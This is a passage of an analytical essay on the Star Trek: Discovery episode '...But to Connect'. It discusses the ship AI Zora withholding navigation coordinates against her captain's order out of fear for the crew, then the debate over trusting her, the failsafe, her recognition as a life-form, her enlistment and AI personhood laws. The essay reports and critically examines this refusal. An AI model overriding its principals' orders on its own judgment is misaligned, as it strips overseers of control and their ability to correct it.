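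Rillak isn't quite as neutral as she appears either. When Burnham asks which approach she favours, Rillak says Burnham can probably guess. She has to remain impartial because it was hard enough to bring all these worlds together, but she believes Burnham can convince them. The Spool calls Burnham Rillak's stalking horse. Rillak keeps the procedure fair by letting Tarka explain his plan and giving Book the floor, but the delegates don't know that she has encouraged one of the speakers.

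Book speaks first when the session resumes. He introduces himself as a speaker for the dead of Kwejian and says that he feels his family's final moments every day. He says he values diplomacy, but not in circumstances like these. He concedes that using Tarka's weapon carries risk, "but so does not using it," and begs the delegates not to wait until they have lost the people they love. He doesn't mention what Tarka wants from the device, although he knows by now.

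Because of his grief, Book understands better than anyone else in the room what harm delay may cause, but grief doesn't help him judge whether the weapon would prevent more deaths than it caused. TV Obsessive compares him with Stamets, who finds it hard to trust Zora because of his experience with Control. Unlike Book, Stamets can talk to the being he fears.

Rillak asks someone to speak for the opposing side. The room stays silent until Burnham, who had been reluctant to oppose Book in public, volunteers. TrekNews.net finds it hard to believe that nobody else in so large an assembly has anything to say.

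### The two speeches

The episode cuts between Burnham's speech to the delegates and Stamets's speech to Zora. Burnham says that people's experiences shape them, which makes the decision difficult. Stamets tells Zora that he would like to trust her as he trusts the rest of the crew, but finds it really hard. Burnham says that they must reach for understanding before they start down a path that could destroy both sides. In the next shot, Stamets tells Zora, "I'm trying to understand you." He can't see why the others are so comfortable with her when he is not.

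Reactor thinks the speeches are masterfully intercut, because Burnham is asking the assembly to overcome the same fear that Stamets is struggling with. TrekNews.net calls them heavy-handed and would have let each stand alone, since viewers may lose track of two monologues at once. The intercutting makes the two decisions look more alike than they are.

Stamets then offers to trust Zora if she will trust the crew in return. He calls trust a choice and tells her that they need the coordinates.

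The exchange asks more of Zora than of Stamets. He offers a change of attitude, which he could take back at any time. She would give up her only means of keeping the crew at home, and once they have the coordinates she can't make them forget. The crew also still has the failsafe, and Kovich has not yet ruled out extraction. But Stamets already depends on her for air, heat and gravity, so he takes a risk by staying aboard.

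Zora asks for a moment to think. When she returns, she says that trust is both emotional and logical, so she began by assessing the crew's behaviour. She found from the data that they consistently act with care for others and for the Federation, and says she "hadn't considered that earlier". Some fear may remain, but she finds this result calming and Stamets's request for trust in return understandable. She thanks him for reaching out and displays the coordinates.

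Reactor's reviewer especially likes that Zora reaches this conclusion by rationally analysing her emotional response. Her analysis raises her opinion of the people who will decide whether to face the Ten-C, though the Ten-C remain just as dangerous. In the off-switch game, a robot likewise has more reason to defer to a human whose judgment it rates highly.

It is odd, though, that she needed Stamets to suggest this, since her memory contains all of Discovery's logs and she could have checked the crew's record before refusing the order. Presumably fear narrowed her attention, much as it did in the rift. She gives up the coordinates because Stamets has persuaded her, after Burnham's direct order failed. This makes it more likely that she means what she says about trust, but we don't know what she will do the next time an argument fails to persuade her.

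### How far the parallel holds

The Spool observes that both stories ask whether to meet the unknown with fear or trust. GamesRadar+ thinks the similarities and contrasts between the two debates strengthen both. The contrasts matter more for judging the decisions.

Zora has lived with this crew for more than a season and recently brought nearly all of them back alive from the pattern buffer. Doug Jones, who plays Saru, argues in the official aftershow, The Ready Room, that she could have destroyed them long ago if she had wanted to. Her record is good evidence of her wishes so far, though her emotions are new and still changing. The delegates at the assembly know the Ten-C only through the anomaly, which has destroyed a whole planet. If past conduct were the only test, the crew should trust Zora and the delegates should fear the Ten-C.

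However, the delegates don't need to trust the Ten-C to support contact. Approaching them is a way to find out what they want, and it puts a ship at risk without giving them any new power. Trusting Zora means leaving her in control of Discovery. The crew therefore needs, and has, much better evidence about her than the delegates need about the Ten-C.

Delay leads to deaths in both cases. Zora's silence holds up any peaceful approach, and contact itself will take time. GamesRadar+ notes that Burnham accepts that more people may die in the short term because she thinks antagonizing such a powerful species is even riskier. In her speech, she asks the delegates who they want to be, but says little about the people who may die while the ship is on its way. Book answers that they don't have the luxury of philosophical questions.

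### The vote

Rillak asks those in favour of peaceful first contact to raise a hand and those in favour of striking the anomaly not to. Abstentions therefore count as votes for the weapon, which, if anything, makes it harder for Burnham's side to win. Contact still wins, "overwhelmingly" according to Gizmodo Australia. Buhlert notes that even the Ferengi vote for it, while Earth and Orion vote against.

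TV Obsessive finds it unclear who is entitled to vote and on whose behalf. Federation members and non-members seem to count equally, Earth has sent a general instead of its leader, and Burnham votes without obviously representing any world. Her vote is harder to defend than giving non-members an equal vote, which is well justified because the anomaly threatens everyone and a failed strike could bring retaliation on worlds outside the Federation too.

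Rillak promises to share all data with the losing side and hopes they will keep working with her. One of the makers says in The Ready Room that they included this promise to show that people who disagree can still collaborate.

Critics disagree about whether the delegates faced a real dilemma. The Spool acknowledges good points on both sides but calls the framing "a little too black and white", because Tarka's plan needs a weapon that destroys subspace, while respected species oppose it by appealing to the Federation's values. Buhlert thinks T'Rina is obviously right, since so many threats in *Star Trek* turn out to be misunderstandings. Doux Reviews' *Star Trek Discovery* (2022) instead praises both plots as well-thought-out dilemmas without easy solutions.

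The Spool has the stronger argument about the writing. The episode has an arrogant man with a secret motive and a banned bomb argue for a strike, which makes the case easy to reject without answering it. Book's point about the harm waiting could do would have been much harder to dismiss if the weapon had been legal and its inventor honest. Buhlert's reason would also be dangerous for the delegates to rely on, because they don't know they are characters in a *Star Trek* story.

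### The theft of the drive

Discovery is to take the lead in approaching the Ten-C, but Book and Tarka don't accept the decision. Tarka steals a new version of the spore drive, the technology that lets Discovery jump almost instantly across the galaxy. The new drive is small enough to carry and quick to install in any ship. It still needs a navigator, and only Stamets and Book can navigate. They fit the drive to Book's ship and leave to destroy the anomaly themselves. Book sends his cat, Grudge, to Burnham's quarters with a note saying that he loves her.

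Much like Zora that morning, Book wants to protect people, believes that those in charge have misjudged the danger, and overrides their decision. But Zora refused openly and changed her mind after listening to Stamets, while Book acts in secret after hearing the arguments and losing the vote. His plan is also far harder to reverse, because Starfleet could still use the coordinates after a delay, but nobody can undo an isolytic explosion.

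Buhlert jokes that Zora must have been asleep on the job, since she raises no alarm as Book's ship departs. Burnham learns of the departure only because she finds Grudge in her quarters and asks where Book is. Zora immediately tells her that he is aboard his ship, which is leaving the shuttle bay.

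## The ruling, Zora's enlistment and what became of her

Kovich waits until Zora has handed over the coordinates, then asks Stamets what he would say to extracting Zora. Stamets calls it a bad idea. Soon afterwards, Kovich announces his "official determination that Zora is, indeed, a new life-form," according to the University of Auckland captions. Zora says that "being seen" feels marvellous. Saru concludes that Starfleet's rule against integrated AI does not apply to her, and Kovich agrees.

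### A new life-form

The argument is that the rule keeps sentient AI out of Starfleet's ships, but Zora is a new life-form, so the rule doesn't cover her. This works only if a new life-form can't also be an AI. The characters come closest to arguing for this during the search of her code, when someone asks whether all AIs can dream and is told that none can unless somebody has programmed them to. Zora then suggests that "artificial intelligence" may not fully define her. She describes herself as the sum of the sphere's life and of Discovery's systems, logs, missions and history, and as more than that sum.

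If nobody programmed Zora to dream, she has outgrown her programming, but she may still be an AI, and the kind that Starfleet would worry about most. The logic is also flawed, because the rule bans only fully sentient AI, and if full sentience turns an AI into a life-form, every AI the rule covers would be exempt from it.

Kovich therefore needs some other fact about Zora if the rule is still to forbid anything, and her origin is the obvious one. Britt stresses that nobody built her and calls her a naturally occurring artificial life-form. On this reading, Starfleet's engineers still may not build a sentient ship, but Starfleet can accept one that develops on its own.

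That keeps to the rule's wording but not its purpose. Zora controls the same airlocks and torpedoes whether she is an AI or a life-form. Her origin may even make her harder to predict, because nobody has a plan of her mind, whereas M-5's inventor could at least tell Captain Kirk what he had put into his computer. Kovich also rules only on what Zora is. He never says whether she poses a risk, although he had told her that he could extract her if he found that she did.

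The Spool says the ruling "seems like a cheat", and as legal reasoning it does. Kovich could have admitted that the rule covers Zora and made an exception for her, with reasons and conditions. Starfleet could then have reviewed the exception if she refused another order. But his ruling is better for Zora in one way, because she won't stop being a life-form if she misbehaves, while an exception would have depended on her conduct.

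Reactor's reviewer calls the solution "elegant and brilliant", though he mostly admires the next step. The rule forbids sentient equipment, but sentient beings can enlist, so Zora can stay aboard as a member of the crew. The reviewer cites the holographic doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager*, who also went from tool to officer, but more gradually. The doctor is a good precedent for accepting a program as a colleague but a weaker one for letting a program run the ship, because his crewmates could switch him off and Voyager would keep flying.

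### The android Data's case

The dispute in "The Measure of a Man" begins when Commander Bruce Maddox, a cyberneticist, wants to shut Data down and take him apart to learn how to build more androids like him. Data refuses because he doubts that the nuances of his experiences would survive the procedure. He then resigns from Starfleet to escape the order, but Maddox argues that Data is property and so can't resign.

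Captain Phillipa Louvois, the sector's legal officer, at first agrees with Maddox. Picard demands a formal hearing and speaks for Data. Louvois is short of staff, so she makes Commander Riker, Data's friend, argue the other side. Riker turns Data off in court to show that he is only a machine.

Picard asks Maddox what a being needs in order to be sentient. Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness, and admits that Data meets at least the first two. Nobody can say how to measure the third. Picard also challenges Maddox to prove that Picard himself is sentient, and warns that a ruling for Starfleet would condemn Data and all the androids after him to slavery.

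Louvois rules as narrowly as she can. She says that Data is a machine but not Starfleet's property, and that he may choose, without ruling that he is conscious. She doesn't know whether he has a soul, or whether she does, and she wants him to have "the freedom to explore that question himself", a line that Trekkie Feminist's *The Measure of a Man* praises for its humility. A later episode, "The Offspring", suggests that her decision protected only Data.

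Kovich declares what Zora is without giving any criteria and doesn't say what she may choose, which is almost the reverse of Louvois's approach. Louvois's approach would have suited Zora better, because she needs protection from being forced out of the ship, and a court can grant that without deciding whether she is a new kind of life.

Data's earlier hearing is less helpful in addressing Stamets's fears, since nobody there thinks Data is dangerous. Data also has an off switch, but it is much milder than the failsafe Zora built because others can turn him back on.

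Kovich told Burnham that Discovery belongs to Starfleet, but Zora regards the ship as her body. If both are right, Starfleet owns the body of a being it has just recognized as a life-form. Data, who won the right to refuse an experiment, could have left Starfleet on his own, whereas Zora could leave only by taking the ship with her or giving up her body.

In *Should Robots Have Rights?*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Trystan Goetze suggests that Picard's real point is that we may never be able to prove who is sentient. A mistake could do so much harm that we shouldn't make someone's rights depend on the proof. Goetze then turns to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who thinks it may matter more whether a robot is our friend, colleague or relative. In his view, if a robot seems like a person to those who live with it, that relationship is enough to give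 it an important kind of moral status.

Zora has a strong case on this view. She calls the crew her family, and most of them already treat her as part of it. But a machine could win people's affection without feeling anything. Their affection is also weak evidence that it is safe, so Stamets can owe Zora kindness and still not want her to control the airlocks.

Several American states have already passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), excludes AI and any type of machine from the state code's definition of a "person". Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding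 back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, but Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, expected no AI regulation to pass by the December deadline. Many of the legislators want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, a sensible aim that Tennessee's definition serves without ruling on what a machine can feel. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws and bills it covers has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. Under a law like the one proposed in Ohio, Kovich would have had to rule against Zora whatever he found in her code.

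### Joining Starfleet

When Kovich asks about extraction, Stamets is still uneasy. "I feel good about today," he says. "It's tomorrow that worries me." Kovich tells him to say this to Zora. Stamets tells her he knows she means well, but she could still put her feelings above the crew's needs and the captain's orders. Everyone else on the ship is part of a chain of command, which he describes as an agreement that lets them work together and keep each other safe, but Zora is not. She says she would very much like to be, and he says he was hoping for that answer.

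After the ruling, Stamets proposes that Zora join Starfleet as a specialist. If Burnham and Admiral Vance agreed, she would swear an oath to uphold Starfleet's bylaws and be bound by the same rules as everyone else.

Enlistment is the best idea raised at the hearing. Until now, Burnham has been giving orders to someone who never agreed to take them. If Zora enlists, she promises to follow orders and gains some protection in return. A member of Starfleet who thinks an order is wrong can argue with the captain or go to the admiral, and one who disobeys can expect a court-martial with someone to defend her. The failsafe would have let a frightened crew member kill Zora on the spot.

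Reactor's reviewer thinks a refusal like Zora's can't happen as easily again, because Starfleet has regulations for dealing with insubordination. Burnham's career gives reason to doubt this. In the first episodes of the series, she was a first officer under the same oath, and she knocked out her captain and tried to fire on the Klingons because she was sure it would save the crew. The oath didn't stop her, though Starfleet was able to imprison her afterwards.

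The punishments Starfleet could give Zora are either very mild or close to the worst thing she can imagine. Confinement would change little, because she already spends all her time inside Discovery and wants to stay there. Starfleet could reprimand or demote her, but a new specialist has little rank to lose. If it suspended her from duty, somebody else would have to run the air and gravity. If it dismissed her, she would have to leave the ship, so she would face extraction after all.

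Burnham could take particular systems from Zora, such as the weapons or the airlocks, and put them under manual control. That would be a proportionate punishment and make the crew safer, but nobody suggests it.

Punishment probably wouldn't deter Zora, since she was prepared to be erased for the crew's sake. If the oath works, it will be because she wants to belong to the crew and keep her word, which is also why it works for most of her colleagues. The oath gives Stamets a reason to expect her to obey in the future, as long as she still cares about those things.

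Once Zora has agreed to join, Saru asks whether they can remove the failsafe. Zora points out that it wouldn't be much of a failsafe if she could dismantle it herself, and one of the others gladly does it for her. Kovich leaves to inform "the powers that be" only after this. The crew has given up its one safeguard before Burnham or Vance has approved the arrangement that replaces it, and the episode never shows Zora taking the oath. They were right not to keep a device that could only kill her, but they could have waited a day and used the time to think of a milder safeguard.

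### Kovich's admission

Before Kovich leaves, Stamets asks whether he would really have extracted Zora. Kovich answers that he was evaluating Stamets and the others as much as Zora, and that he now sees both sides are capable of partnership. Otherwise, he says, he would have recommended reassigning Stamets to another ship, and Stamets replies, "As it should be."

There is a good case for this, since a ship that is a person needs a crew that can live with her. Stamets could move to another ship, but Zora would lose her body if she left Discovery. Kovich also couldn't have learned much about the partnership by examining only one partner.

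The Spool finds the twist "too neat and too easy". The twist also makes Kovich look worse than the episode seems to intend. He told everyone that full transparency was critical, yet he hid half of what he was testing. Zora, afraid of losing the ship, offered to let the crew erase her. If Kovich never meant to take it from her, he let her make that offer under an empty threat. His words don't quite prove that he never meant to, since he might still have extracted her if she had turned violent. However, *Recap* also takes him to mean that he would have moved Stamets instead of Zora.

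Moving Stamets would have been a strange way to make the ship safer, because he raised the most serious concerns at the hearing and was the person most likely to notice if Zora changed for the worse. Discovery would also have lost its navigator just as Book, the only other person who could navigate, was about to leave with Tarka.

### Jones's argument and the off-switch

In The Ready Room, Doug Jones says that Saru feels for Zora because Saru knows what it is like to be the odd one out. Jones acknowledges that there is always a chance of a computer going rogue, but argues that Zora could have destroyed the crew long ago.

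His argument is a good reply to the suspicion that Zora secretly hates the crew. In "Stormy Weather", when nearly all of them were stored as data and Burnham had collapsed from the heat, Zora could have let them die and blamed the rift.

Zora's clean record is a weaker reply to Stamets, who is worried about the future. Suppose that each day carries the same chance of disaster, that nobody has any idea how large it is, and that *n* days have passed safely. A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace then puts the chance that the next *m* days will also be safe at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After one safe year, the chance of another is only about 50%, and the chance of ten more is about 9%. These figures are too pessimistic for Zora, because the crew knows a lot about her besides the number of safe days. They have to rely on that knowledge, though, since a clean record of a year or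 so isn't enough to show that she will be safe for decades. Her emotions are also still developing, so the risk may not stay the same.

Later in the same programme, a narrator introduces a montage of *Star Trek*'s troublesome machines and jokes that it's best to "keep one finger on the off-switch". The examples include Data's evil brother Lore and a computer that rules a planet as a tyrant. They look alarming because the makers picked them for the trouble they caused. Even so, one is a harmless program that only wants attention, and an engineer gives it a home.

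Jones and the narrator don't really contradict each other, because people can think a colleague is probably safe and still want a way to stop her if they are wrong. The kind of switch matters, and one like Data's would have been far better than the failsafe. Discovery had neither kind of switch by the time viewers heard the joke.

### Zora's later story

The rest of season 4 mostly justifies Stamets's decision to trust her. Discovery's journey to the Ten-C is as dangerous as Zora feared, but the crew gets home. The Ten-C had not understood that they were killing intelligent beings, and they withdraw the anomaly once this is explained to them. In "Species Ten-C", Zora tells her crewmates that something feels wrong aboard, instead of acting on her worry alone as she had before. Her warning helps them discover that Tarka has tampered with the ship.

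In "Face the Strange", from April 2024, Burnham and her new first officer, Rayner, jump through time. One jump takes them decades ahead, to a future in which an enemy has destroyed the Federation's headquarters. Discovery is deserted except for Zora, who at first takes Burnham for a dream. Burnham and Rayner prevent this future, but it shows that Zora, who lives for her crew, can outlive all of them.

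The series finale, "Life, Itself", came out the following month. In its last scenes, set many years later, Admiral Burnham takes Discovery on a final voyage. Starfleet has removed the ship's 32nd-century parts to make it look as it did originally. Zora must wait alone in deep space under a Red Directive, a secret order of the highest priority. Burnham doesn't know the order's purpose and can tell Zora only one word she has overheard, "Craft".

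In the short film "Calypso", Zora has been alone for almost a thousand years when she rescues a soldier named Craft from an escape pod. He wants to go home to his wife and child, but Zora can't take him there because her captain ordered her to hold position. The crew has never come back.

Michelle Paradise, who ran the series with Alex Kurtzman, explains the ending in StarTrek.com's *WARP FIVE*. The writers made the season without knowing it would be the last, and added the final scenes after they found out. They wanted to resolve the loose thread from "Calypso", in which the ship carries its old registry number, 1031, without the "A" it gained in the refit, and to satisfy people who had never seen the short. The Red Directive was an efficient way to do this because viewers already knew it as "shorthand for important mission - so go do it."

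These reasons are sensible for a writer with one scene left, but they all concern the plot and the audience. The outcome is harsh for Zora. Starfleet wouldn't post a human officer somewhere for a thousand years with no companion and no date of return, even though it sends people on lonely and dangerous missions. Zora also can't properly agree to the mission if nobody will tell her what it is for. Stamets told her that trust had to go both ways, and she gave the crew a full explanation even when she was defying an order.

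The finale also reveals that "Kovich" is a code name for Daniels, a time-travelling agent from the earlier series *Star Trek: Enterprise*. If he already knew at the hearing that Starfleet would need Zora for this mission, he had an undisclosed reason to keep her in the ship. Nothing in "...But to Connect" confirms this. *WARP FIVE* quotes Paradise as saying that the writers didn't settle on his identity right away and might have done so during season 4.

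"Calypso" is still the best evidence of how Zora keeps a promise. She obeys her last order for centuries, though nobody is left to punish her, and even after she falls in love with Craft. She has also changed since the hearing, where she withheld the coordinates from her crew because the journey might have killed them, as she now gives Craft an untested shuttle and lets him go.
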